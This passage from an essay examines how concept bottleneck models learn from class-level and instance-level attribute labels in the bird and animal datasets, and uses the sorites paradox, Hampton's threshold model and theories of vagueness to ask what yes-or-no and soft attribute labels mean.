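Another popular dataset, Animals with Attributes, has attribute labels only for whole classes, not for individual photographs. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) introduced it in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*. It pairs more than 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with an older table by Osherson and colleagues, which records how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. The aim was to use attributes alone to recognise animals that had no training photographs, so one list per animal was a natural choice. ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the data, released a second version with 37,322 new photographs and the same table.

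*What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?* (2016) points out that all photographs of the same kind of animal in this dataset have the same attributes. The original numbers measure association, which is closer to typicality than to membership conditions. People may strongly associate an attribute with a kind of animal even if some healthy members lack it. However, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2024) describe a binary table in *Animals with Attributes 2 dataset* that indicates whether an animal has each feature.

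Converting the strengths to yes or no requires a cut-off. Accounts of the dataset usually describe it as the average of all the numbers in the table. If so, whether tigers count as having an attribute depends partly on how people rated whales on a different one. Any cut-off turns a weak or strong association into a claim about every animal of that kind.

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) used both datasets in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, and their results suggest how a model might exploit such tables. They measured how often an ordinary bottleneck model got a single attribute right and how often it got the entire list right for a photograph. The last column below shows how often it would get the entire list right if mistakes on different attributes were independent (for the animals, 0.979 to the power of 85).

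| Dataset | Single attributes right | Whole list right | Expected if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 attributes | 97.9% | 80.3% | 16% |
| Birds, 112 attributes | 96.4% | 36.4% | 2% |

The mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of photographs. Some of these may be blurred or badly lit. But you would also expect this pattern from a model that first recognises the animal and then reproduces its list, because it would get every attribute right when it recognised the animal and many wrong when it didn't. The animal attributes include habitat, which a close-up of a face may not show.

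Xu and colleagues' own model got the whole list right for 71.3% of the birds. They credit this to the model having learned which attributes occur together, such as a yellow breast and a yellow belly. But when every bird of a species has the same list, the species determines all the attributes, so it is hard to tell whether the model has learned about plumage or just the table of attributes for each species.

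### What the individual labels support

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (CUB is the bird dataset's usual abbreviation), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) first compared the voted, class-level labels for 112 attributes with the instance-level labels, the original answers about each photograph. The two agreed in about 82% of cases, and in about 84% when the researchers counted only answers that workers had marked as definite.

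For a typical photograph, the worker's labels therefore differ from the species' list on about 20 of the 112 attributes. In 64–65% of these disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the list marks as absent, so the vote removed roughly 13 attributes per photograph and added 7. A hidden leg or tail can explain many of the additions. The removals are what you would expect if the vote discards a species' less common plumages, but careless workers who ticked too many boxes would also produce them.

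The 82% agreement is also less impressive because absent attributes outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, as Koh and colleagues report. Someone who answered "absent" every time would also agree with most of the voted labels.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained three types of predictor to identify a bird's species from the individual labels, without any photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds. Guessing would identify 0.5%, so the attributes are informative, but bottleneck models usually identify more than 70%. With the voted labels, the same 112 attributes identify every bird, so the perfect fit between attributes and species comes from the vote.

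It is unclear how much of the gap between 37.5% and 100% is real variation and how much is error. Saralajew and colleagues found many errors, including body and tail labels on photographs that show only a bird's head. They call 37.5% the centre of a reference band, not a strict limit. A photograph also records shades and proportions that yes-or-no labels leave out, so a model could legitimately do better than the labels allow.

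They argue, less cautiously, that a model which judged each photograph by what it shows would match the voted labels only about 82% of the time, so it could score much higher only by inferring attributes from the species. This assumes that the workers correctly reported what the photographs show. If many of the disagreements between their answers and the voted labels are mistakes that the vote corrected, a model that judged every photograph correctly could match the voted labels more often than the workers did.

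In a comparison in the audit's appendix, ordinary bottleneck models trained on the individual labels matched new labels of the same kind 80.0% of the time, but matched the voted labels, which they had never seen, 84.1% of the time. Training may have averaged out some of the workers' errors, as voting does. The difference might also be partly because the voted labels contain more absences, which are easier to predict. Models trained on the voted labels matched them 94.6% of the time, but matched the individual labels only 81.1% of the time. Learning the species' lists very well made them little better than the first models at predicting what a worker would see in a particular photograph.

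### Recognising the bird before its wings

Class-level labels let a model take a shortcut. It can identify the species from any cue and then output the attributes listed for that species. If it always gets the species right, it will score 100% on the attributes, even if it predicts wing color without using the wings in the image. High attribute accuracy therefore can't rule out this shortcut, though Koh and colleagues took it as a sign that the model's attributes match the real ones.

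To find out whether models do something like this, Saralajew and colleagues restricted the receptive field, the area of the photograph that each attribute score can depend on. In an ordinary network it covers most or all of the picture, so the score for "black wing" can depend on the head, the pose or the background. They replaced the network with versions that score small square patches of the 224-pixel-wide photographs and keep the highest score. Then they trained a linear predictor to identify species from the attribute scores.

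| Area available to each score | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Restricting the network from the whole photograph to the largest patch lowered attribute accuracy by about 5 points and species accuracy by about 29. So the unrestricted network's scores contained a lot of information about the species that contributed little to attribute accuracy. Some of it may be legitimate, since a wing pattern may not fit into 33 pixels. The restricted networks also differ from the ordinary one in other ways, and Saralajew and colleagues don't claim that patch size alone explains the drop in accuracy.

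The paper also examines three other ways species information could enter the scores. Joint training, in which errors about the species also shape the attribute scores, raised species accuracy with the 33-pixel patches from 43% to 55% but reduced attribute accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Making all attributes share one internal representation lowered both kinds of accuracy, although this may be a side effect of the scoring method.

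The third way involves the overall size of the network's features. An attribute score usually depends on this size as well as on how well the features match the attribute. When Saralajew and colleagues removed the effect of size in an ordinary model, attribute accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

Leakage of this kind doesn't require soft scores. When an ordinary joint model's scores were rounded to yes or no, the species accuracy obtainable from them fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With one distinct list per species, the yes-or-no answers can identify the bird. Concept embedding models, which use a vector for each attribute, could also pass species information through those vectors. They reached 76.9% species accuracy, but a predictor given only their attribute scores reached 69.7%, so they relied partly on information that was missing from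 the scores.

### The head in place of the wing

With small patches, you can see exactly which part of the photograph produced a score. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part of the bird. They trained the 33-pixel model once on class-level labels and once on instance-level labels, and tested only attributes that the model had correctly detected as present.

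| Part the attribute describes | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model scored body, wing and tail attributes mainly from the head. This worked because the head is often the most distinctive part of a bird, and if every bird of a species has the same label for "black wing", the head predicts that label even when the wing is hidden. The head predicted labels for individual photographs less well, and a model trained on them used the correct body part more often. It still rarely located tails and legs, which are small and often at the edge of the bird.

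A stricter test used pairs of attributes that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. It measured how often the model's patch lay closer to the right part than to the other one. With class-level labels, this happened 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. Instance-level labels again helped slightly, raising the figure to 56.9%.

The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that an attribute describes and measured how far the attribute's score fell. In the 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, where scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random area. This suggests that the model uses the described part, but much more for head attributes than for others. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their attributes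 by only 0.135.

In a concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by only 0.034 on average. That was about twice the effect of blurring a random area, and it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Part of the reason may be that scores near 1 change little when the raw score falls. A drop in the raw score from 6 to 4, for example, lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. But users see the probability, so someone could blur out a bird's wing, get a different predicted species, and still find "black wing" marked as present with almost the same score.

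### Correcting an unusual bird

This matters most when someone tries to correct the model. Suppose a birder checks the wing in a photograph and changes the score for "black wing". If that score has actually depended on the head, the label predictor has learned to use it as evidence about the species as a whole. The birder's correction is only about the wing, so it may not have the intended effect. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but didn't test corrections. The problem may be mild for a typical bird, whose wing matches the species' list, but it is more serious for unusual birds.

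Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs, though some have white ones. After the vote, "black underparts" is on the list for every black tern. The model may therefore get the species of a white-underparted tern wrong when it predicts that attribute correctly, and is more likely to get the species right when it wrongly predicts black underparts. Correcting the attribute helps the model classify such a bird only if the new value matches the majority's, so a careful birder who enters what the photograph shows would make a wrong classification more likely.

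Experiments with simulated corrections don't reveal this problem, because the program takes its answers from the voted lists and so marks a tern with a white belly as having a black one. Each species has its own list, so correcting every attribute amounts to giving the model the species. An error of 0% at that point is therefore no evidence that people could achieve the same.

When Koh and colleagues corrected the model's predicted attributes, they set the attributes of any part hidden in the photograph to 0. But in training, 0 meant that the species lacks the attribute. The training data lists a black wing for the black tern, for example, even when the wing is out of view. Shin and colleagues tried this method on photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error rose to more than seven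 times its original level.

Shin and colleagues worry more about models that classify people. In their example, a model predicts someone's occupation from a photograph, with race among its attributes, and most of the physicians in the training data are white. Majority voting would label every physician in the data as white, so the model could recognise an Asian physician as a physician only by first misclassifying that person as white. They admit that the example may be exaggerated, and few people would want to build this model. But majority voting works the same way here as it does for the terns, and it would have the same effect on any medical dataset in which a minority of patients with a disease show different signs.

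Training on labels for individual birds avoids giving every bird the majority's attributes, but it lowered accuracy in Saralajew and colleagues' tests. The ordinary joint model identified 72.6% of the birds when trained on class-level labels and 58.2% when trained on instance-level ones. Splitting a species into males, females and young birds before voting might keep more of the accuracy, if each bird's group is known, but every bird within a group would still get the same list.

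The bottleneck design doesn't require the vote. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used instance-level labels, so two knees with the same grade of arthritis can have different bone spurs. But radiologists had recorded most of the attributes only for patients who had at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting the missing attributes to zero, assuming that people without arthritis didn't have these signs. The attributes then couldn't distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades.

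## Borderline cases and yes-or-no attributes

Splitting "crow" into attributes such as "black wing" replaces one category with several that look easier to judge. "Black wing" is a category because it groups some wings together and leaves out others, and "hooked beak" and "buff" are categories for the same reason. Any of them may lack a definition, just as "game" and "furniture" may.

You could define a hooked beak as one whose upper half curves down over the tip of the lower half. This definition fits eagles and parrots, but it sets no minimum for the curve, and many songbirds have a slight overhang. The bird dataset lists "hooked", "hooked seabird" and "all-purpose" as separate beak shapes. People learn to apply these names from pictures, not from a list of conditions. "Buff", a pale yellowish brown, is even harder to define because it has no obvious simpler parts, so someone who doesn't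 know the word needs to see a sample.

Breaking a class into attributes therefore moves the problem of borderline cases from the class to its attributes. The classical theory has the same difficulty. It ends the regress of definitions with undefined primitives, such as Locke's yellowness. But if it is unclear whether a sample is yellow, Locke's definition of gold won't settle whether the sample is gold, even if the rest of the definition is exact. This is why some classical theorists don't allow vague terms in definitions.

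Having a definition is different from having a sharp boundary. "Bachelor" has a definition, but some young men are borderline adults, so they are borderline bachelors too. The rule "at least three of these six attributes" makes no single attribute necessary, yet it has a sharp boundary if the attributes do. A yes-or-no attribute assumes a sharp boundary but not a definition. The concept predictor learns "hooked beak" from labelled photographs without being told what makes a beak hooked, but someone has to label every photograph 1 or 0.

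### A row of wings

Imagine 101 painted wings in a row, numbered from 0 to 100. Wing 0 is jet black, wing 100 is buff, and each wing is so slightly paler than the one before that nobody can see the difference between neighbours. Now consider this argument:

1. Wing 0 is black.
2. If a wing in the row is black, so is the next one.
3. Therefore wing 100 is black.

The conclusion follows if you apply the second premise 100 times, and each application seems harmless. But the conclusion is false. You can also run the argument backwards, from the premise that wing 100 isn't black to the conclusion that wing 0 isn't either. This is the sorites paradox, which historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, gives a version about height, which starts with a man one metre tall, adds a tenth of a millimetre at a time, and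 concludes that nobody is tall.

Words that allow this kind of argument are vague, meaning they have borderline cases. Some wings near the middle of the row are neither clearly black nor clearly not black, even to competent judges looking at them in good light.

An annotator who can only answer yes or no has to reject the second premise. If she labels wing 0 with a 1 and wing 100 with a 0, she must give different labels to at least one pair of neighbouring wings, though she can't see any difference between them. With hard scores, the label predictor magnifies the difference in labels. If "black wing" has a weight of 2 for crows, the crow's total may stay the same from wing 0 to wing 47 and then drop by 2 at wing 48.

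The problem grows with the number of attributes. If ten attributes of a bird are borderline and each could be marked yes or no, a careful annotator could defend any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attribute lists for the same photograph.

### Four reasons for a doubtful label

When two annotators disagree about a wing, vagueness is only one of the possible reasons.

| Reason for doubt | Example | What would settle it |
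|---|---|---|
| Hidden part | A branch covers the wing | Another photograph of the same bird |
| Mistake | A worker ticks "black" for a plainly brown wing | A more careful look |
| Different standards | One worker's "red" is another's "rufous" | Agreeing on how to use the words |
| Borderline case | Wing 50, in full view | Nothing more that anyone could see |

If a part is hidden or an annotator makes a mistake, there is still a right answer to find. If annotators use different standards, clear cases have a right answer once they agree on what the terms mean. In a borderline case, such as a wing halfway between black and buff, everyone can see the wing and nobody has been careless, but there is no right answer for further effort to find. Asking annotators how certain they are doesn't solve this, because they can be completely certain that the wing is halfway between the two colors.

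Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, distinguish people who use different criteria for a category from people who use the same criterion but set different cut-offs. Someone who thinks sports must be strenuous will count hiking as a sport more readily than darts, while someone who cares about rules and competition will do the reverse. Two people who both care about effort will rank hiking above darts, but they may disagree about whether hiking is strenuous enough to be a sport.

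Verheyen and Storms call the first kind of difference ambiguity and the second vagueness. They looked for both in the yes-or-no judgments of 250 students about eight categories, using a statistical model that sorts people into groups whose members rank the items in the same order and differ only in how strict they are. One group would be enough if vagueness explained all the disagreement, but they found evidence of ambiguity as well.

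One worker might judge a wing's colour by most of its feathers and another by its darkest ones. Written instructions could remove this difference, but two workers who both judge by most of the feathers still have to decide how dark is dark enough, and for wing 50 either decision would be reasonable.

Separating these causes requires several people to judge the same fully visible thing, preferably twice. The bird dataset doesn't include such judgments, but psychologists have collected them for everyday words.

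### Cups, bowls and parachutes

In *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of containers that varied in width relative to depth. People named typical cups and bowls consistently but disagreed about drawings in between, such as one too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup (described in Misra and Rayz, *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, 2021). As the containers became wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", with no sudden change at any width.

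Labov also asked people to imagine the same containers in use, and they were more likely to call a container a bowl if it held food such as mashed potatoes, as the curves reproduced in Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle* illustrate. So the boundary moved although the drawing stayed the same. Labov summarized his findings in a formula that is partly a definition and partly a probability. A round container is always a cup if its width is close enough to its depth, and beyond that range the chance that it is called a cup falls steadily to zero. A handle or a hot drink inside widens the range.

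Context probably affects attributes as well. A dark brown wing may look black on a pale bird and brown on a crow. If everyone judged wings in the same context, their labels would be easier to compare, but the boundary between brown and black still wouldn't be sharp. In each of Labov's contexts, people still disagreed about some containers.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks that ordinary words for simple objects can be defined, and in *Cups and mugs* (1984) she tries to prove it by writing the definitions. Labov's results are evidence that "cup" has no sharp boundary, but they don't refute her, because a word without a sharp boundary can still have a definition in vague terms. If part of being a cup is being made for hot drinks, for example, then what people imagine inside a container would naturally influence whether they call it a cup.

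In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg tested whether people make the same category judgments when asked twice. Thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and made all the decisions again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was.

In *A probabilistic threshold model*, Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010) report students' judgments about which things are vehicles. All the students said that a car is a vehicle and an apartment isn't, and none changed either answer between sessions. For a parachute, 52% of the answers were yes, and 30% of the students changed their answer between sessions. Its average typicality rating was 4.38 out of 10.

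If each student had a firm opinion about parachutes, and about half thought they were vehicles, nobody would have changed their answer. If every student had answered at random each time, with a 52% chance of saying yes, about half would have changed (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.50). The actual figure was 30%, so some of the disagreement was probably between people with different standards, and some was within individuals who could have answered either way. Hampton draws the same conclusion from the whole set of items, on which people disagreed with one another more than with themselves.

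Mistakes don't explain this well, because careless students should sometimes have got cars and apartments wrong too. No part of a parachute was hidden either, since the students were judging words and knew what a parachute is.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found that for 324 of them, about two thirds, between 5% and 95% of the answers were yes. The researchers had included many doubtful items, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of everyday things are borderline. But the categories were familiar ones, such as fruit, clothing and furniture, and the students were fluent speakers who knew the words.

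### The threshold model

Hampton proposes that people judge how similar an item is to their idea of the category and say yes if the similarity passes a cut-off. The cut-off varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next. If an item's similarity is far above the range of cut-offs, everyone says yes, and if it is far below, everyone says no. In between, the proportion who say yes rises with similarity in an S-shaped curve.

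This also explains how robins and penguins can both be clear cases of birds even though robins are more typical. Both are similar enough to pass anyone's cut-off, but robins pass it by more. Hampton compares this to marking exams, where two students can both pass even if one has a higher mark.

To test the model, Hampton used typicality ratings as a measure of similarity. He assumed that people's cut-offs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and fitted the equation

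z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

after adjusting the ratings for differences between categories. Here z is a position on the bell curve, and the area to the left of it is the predicted share of yes answers. An item with a typicality of 4 should get about 26% yes answers, one with 5 about 48%, and one with 6 about 70%. The equation accounted for some 86% of the variation between items. Clear members and non-members make such a fit easier, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers was still 0.85 for the 324 doubtful items alone.

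Stoves and refrigerators were exceptions. People counted them as furniture less often than their typicality predicted, and Hampton suggests that people may have thought of them as appliances instead. Similarly, a worker may reject the colour "buff" for a wing that is fairly buff because "brown" is also on the list and fits better.

Verheyen, Hampton and Storms use a slightly different curve. In their version, the probability that a person says yes to an item is

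P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

where β is the item's similarity to the category, θ is the person's cut-off, and α sets how steep the curve is. If β equals θ, the probability is 0.5. If α is 1 and the item is one unit above the cut-off, the probability is 0.73, and if it is one unit below, 0.27. Because each answer is partly a matter of chance, a student can change her mind about parachutes without having moved her cut-off.

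This is the logistic function σ that a bottleneck model uses to convert raw attribute scores into probabilities. If h is the list of features that the network has computed from a photograph, a typical attribute unit calculates

P(black wing) = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h is a weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. If you treat w·h as αβ and −b as αθ, the two formulas are identical. The weighted sum measures how much the wing resembles the black wings in the training data, and the constant sets the cut-off.

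However, the similarity is only formal. The psychological model has a separate cut-off for each person, while the attribute unit has one constant for everyone. A score of 0.5 from the network could also result from a blurred photograph, which has nothing to do with how people use "black".

The logistic curve also never reaches 0 or 1. Hampton finds this hard to accept for membership, because a mountain would then be furniture to some tiny degree. He suggests a curve that starts at 0 where the borderline region begins and reaches 1 where it ends. Membership is 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 a quarter of the way through the region, 0.5 halfway through, and 0.875 three quarters of the way through.

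On either curve, the chance of a yes for wing 50 is close to a half. A single yes-or-no label for it is little better than a coin toss, although it looks the same in the training data as the label for wing 0.

### What a forced answer would mean

The threshold model predicts what people will say about wing 50, but not whether the wing is black. The three main philosophical theories of borderline cases differ on what a label of 1 or 0 means for a wing like this.

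According to epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defended in *Vagueness* (1994), the row has a last black wing, but we can't know which one it is. Suppose it is wing 52. If people had used the word "black" slightly differently, the last black wing would have been wing 51, and nobody would have noticed. So even someone who correctly guessed wing 52 wouldn't know that it was the last black one. On this view, a forced label is always correct or incorrect. Epistemicism suits a table of ones and zeros best, though it offers no way to check the entries for borderline wings.

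The main objection is that nothing seems able to put the boundary at wing 52. People's use of "black" determines what the word means, but that use seems much too loose to pick out a shade that nobody can tell from the next. Williamson replies that use can determine the boundary in ways too complicated for us to trace. His reply is hard to disprove, but accepting it means believing in a very precise fact that no one could ever find.

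Supervaluationists think there is no such fact. "Black" leaves the middle of the row undecided, and there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, which Hampton calls completions. A statement is true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. "Wing 0 is black" is true, "wing 100 is black" is false, and "wing 50 is black" is neither. But "wing 50 is either black or not black" is true, because every completion counts the wing as one or the other.

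On this view, a forced label is a stipulation. It isn't a mistake to label wing 50 black, but anyone who does must also label wing 49 black. People seem to respect this constraint when they can compare cases. In an experiment Hampton reports, people who judged pairs of colours near the boundary between blue and purple got the order wrong only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. But nothing enforces the constraint when different workers label different photographs. If one labels wing 45 "not black" and another labels wing 55 "black", each has made an acceptable choice, but their combined table doesn't fit any completion.

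The theory also implies that a rule based on family resemblance can give a clear answer even when some attributes are vague, whereas under a definition one borderline attribute is enough to put membership in doubt. Suppose that a class requires at least three of six attributes, and that a bird clearly has two, clearly lacks one, and is a borderline case of the other three. There are eight ways of settling the three doubtful attributes, and the bird belongs to the class on seven of them. If it clearly had three attributes and were a borderline case of the other three, it would belong on all eight. If the class required all six attributes, that second bird would belong on only one of the eight.

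The usual objection to supervaluationism concerns the statement "there is a last black wing in the row". Every completion has one, so the statement comes out true, but no particular wing is the last black one on all of them. Many philosophers find it hard to accept that something exists if there is no truth about which thing it is. Hampton also objects that the theory replaces one doubtful boundary with two, because it divides the row into clearly black, undecided and clearly not black, and there is no obvious last wing that is clearly black either.

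According to degree theories, wing 50 is black to some degree, perhaps 0.5. The best-known degree theory is fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. On this account of the paradox, the second premise is only almost true, so each step loses a little truth and the losses add up. A yes-or-no label then rounds the degree to 1 or 0. This causes no error at either end of the row, but it causes an error of 0.5 for wing 50 if its degree is 0.5.

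The main objection is about how degrees combine. In Zadeh's logic, the degree of "not black" is 1 minus the degree of "black", and a statement joined by "and" has the lower of the two degrees. "Wing 50 is black and not black" is therefore true to degree 0.5, although it looks like a contradiction. Multiplying the degrees, as some networks with soft logic do, gives 0.25, which is still well above the 0 expected of a contradiction. Hampton replies that people may not hear such statements about borderline cases as contradictions. Saying that a wing "is and isn't black" may describe it quite well.

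Critics also ask what could make a degree 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton answers that people could have asked the same about temperature before there were thermometers. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such a scale is impossible. Unlike a thermometer reading, though, the share of people who call a wing black depends on who you ask and what else they are looking at.

Annotators can't find the right label for wing 50 by looking more closely, whichever of these theories is true. Epistemicists think a right label exists but can't be known, supervaluationists think both labels are acceptable, and degree theorists think neither is accurate.

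### Frege's demand and Wittgenstein's answer

The logician Gottlob Frege wanted to keep vague words out of logic. In 1903, he wrote that a concept must determine, for every object, whether or not the object falls under it. He thought a concept without a sharp boundary isn't really a concept, just as an area on a plane without one isn't really an area. If vague concepts were allowed, the law that everything either has a property or lacks it would fail.

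A table of yes-or-no attributes meets Frege's demand for sharp boundaries because it can only record yes or no, but its entries may not match the meanings of the words that label its columns.

Wittgenstein answers Frege in section 71 of the *Philosophical Investigations*. He asks whether a blurred photograph is a picture of a person at all, and whether it is always an advantage to replace it with a sharp one. A blurred picture is often "exactly what we need". He also imagines telling someone to "stand roughly here" while pointing to a spot. The instruction works even though it marks out no exact area.

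Wittgenstein is right that vague words are useful, and this partly defends the bottleneck too. "Black wing" can help to pick out crows even though it has borderline cases, because a crow's wings are seldom among them. But his example also works because people can adjust what they say, which a 0 or a 1 doesn't allow. If you stand a little too far away, I can ask you to come closer, and a birder who finds a wing hard to describe can call it blackish.

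Dataset builders could instead give the words sharp boundaries, for example by matching wings to a colour chart. In a passage quoted in *Word Meanings*, Labov calls greater precision excellent for technical jargon but self-defeating for ordinary words. Attributes fall between jargon and ordinary words. Dataset builders could treat "buff" as a technical term, but the main attraction of a bottleneck model is that its users already understand the attributes. A birder who corrects the model's prediction of "buff" without the chart would be using the word in a different sense from the one the model learned.

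### Faces that two people describe differently

People disagree much more about some attributes in popular datasets than they do about wing colours. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "oval face", "pointy nose" and "young". In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2023), Wu and colleagues had two people label the same faces independently. The two agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. For high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces, they agreed about as often as you would expect by chance.

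The dataset also contained 5,068 duplicates, whose labels should have matched. Depending on the attribute, between 10 and 860 of them had contradictory labels.

Mistaken labels should be distinguished from labels that are doubtful for other reasons. Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time about whether a man had no beard, so the question usually has a clear answer. But Wu and colleagues estimated from a sample of the original labels that up to 40% of the faces marked as not beardless were labelled wrongly. More careful work could correct those labels, but for oval faces it's unclear what a correction would be. The two annotators may have had different ideas of an oval face, or many faces may be borderline cases, and we can't tell which from one judgment per person.

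### Random errors in the labels

Park, Mun and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), studied how bad labels affect a bottleneck model. They flipped each attribute label in the bird dataset with the same probability γ, then trained ordinary bottleneck models on the result.

| Labels flipped | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every attribute |
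|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping 10% of the labels reduced bird species accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the animal dataset fell less, from 86.5% to 82.3%, even with 20% of the labels flipped. For birds, the damage was concentrated in about 23% of the attributes. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model got these attributes right only 66.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes that most influenced the prediction were all in this 23%.

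Two remedies helped. The first, a training method that seeks network settings where small changes do little harm, raised species accuracy at 20% noise from 50.3% to 54.2%. The second used a program to correct the attributes predicted with the least certainty. With both, five corrections per photograph raised accuracy to 75.2%, slightly better than a model trained on the original labels and left uncorrected.

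Park and colleagues mention subjective disagreement as one source of bad labels, but their experiment doesn't represent it. If c is the original label and ĉ the one used in training, their procedure is

ĉ = c with probability 1 − γ, and ĉ = 1 − c with probability γ.

This procedure assumes that each photograph has a correct label c, either 0 or 1, that is then corrupted. That is reasonable when a part is hidden or someone makes a careless mistake, but wing 50 has no agreed c. Even an epistemicist, who believes that c exists, should object to flipping every label with the same probability γ, since people are far more likely to mislabel wing 50 than wing 0.

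Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable attributes may be more ambiguous in meaning. That is possible, but random flips can't show it, because they don't depend on what the words mean or what the photographs show.

The bird labels that they treat as clean are also questionable, because a majority vote had already overruled disagreements among the workers. The workers' own labels differ from the voted ones nearly as often as the labels with 20% flipped at random do. But training on the workers' labels lowered the species accuracy of Saralajew and colleagues' ordinary model by only 14 points, compared with 24 for the random flips. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways, but a smaller drop is what you would expect if some of the workers' disagreements with the vote reflect what is in the photographs.

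### Labels from machines

In many recent bottleneck models, attribute labels come from a vision-language model (one trained on images and text) instead of people. Some designs use the model's graded scores for how well an image matches a phrase such as "black wing", and others prompt the model for a yes or no.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested three such designs on three datasets in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, comparing the attributes the models learned with labels made by people. The machine-supplied labels sometimes differed noticeably from the experts' labels, even when experts had written the descriptions of the attributes. The models could also predict the right class from poor attributes, as Tapli and colleagues' models did from random strings.

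Debole and colleagues take the human labels as the gold standard. This works well for an attribute like "necktie", where a model that disagrees with people is usually wrong, but less well for "young" or "oval face". If two people agree about oval faces no more often than chance, a model that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

Soft scores don't automatically represent vagueness better than yes-or-no attributes. Misra and Rayz gave a language model statements about temperature and measured how strongly it inferred words such as "cool" and "hot" from them. For a living room at 70 degrees, with no scale specified, the scores were 0.93 for "cool", 0.90 for "warm" and 0.71 for "hot". With a cut-off of 0.5, the room would be all three. They point out that such scores are not degrees of membership, even though the score curves looked roughly as fuzzy logic would predict.

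Today's models are far more capable than the one they tested in 2021, and should make fewer mistakes about neckties and plainly brown wings. But greater accuracy won't supply the missing answer for wing 50. Using a single model to label every photograph may also hide the problem. When human annotators disagree about borderline wings, their disagreement is a sign that the labels are doubtful. A single model with one cut-off can label all the wings in the row consistently, and its table won't show that people would have drawn the line in different places.

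## What a score between zero and one can mean

In most bottleneck models, the concept predictor gives each attribute a soft score rather than a yes or no. In the row of wings, that score can fall slightly at every step from black to buff. If the model adds twice the score for "black wing" to the crow's total, this contribution falls gradually from 2 to 0 over the 100 steps, without the sudden drop at wing 48 that hard labels create.

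Whether a score between zero and one represents a borderline case depends on what the number stands for. Two photographs might both get 0.6 for "black wing" for different reasons. In one, the wing is in full view and very dark brown, and 60% of people would call it black. In the other, a branch hides the wing, and 60% of birds that otherwise look like this one have black wings. Moving the branch would settle the second case, but looking harder at the dark brown wing wouldn't settle the first. A good test of any soft score is whether it distinguishes these two cases.

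### Four readings of 0.6

The score could be the probability that the wing is black, assuming it either is or isn't. A score of 0.6 would then mean a 60% chance that it is. This interpretation fits the hidden wing well, but it fits the dark brown wing only if, as epistemicists think, there is an exact boundary between black and brown that nobody can find.

A score of 0.6 could also be a forecast that 60% of annotators would say yes, or it could mean that the wing is black to degree 0.6. According to *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023), fuzzy logic, which works with degrees, is the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists. Degrees suit the dark brown wing but not the hidden one, which may be jet black.

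Finally, the number may be 0.6 because that value helps the label predictor identify the right species. In that case, it may not reliably describe the wing.

These readings follow different arithmetic. If a wing has one main colour and the probability that it is black is 0.6, the probability that it is brown can't exceed 0.4. But a blackish brown wing could be black to degree 0.6 and brown to degree 0.6. Shares of annotators can also add up to more than 100% if people may tick both colours.

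### What training rewards

Concept predictors usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty of −ln s when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − s) when it is 0, where s is the score. Suppose that the network can't distinguish between 100 photographs, so it has to give them all the same score, and that a share q of them have the label 1. The average penalty is

L(s) = −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s)

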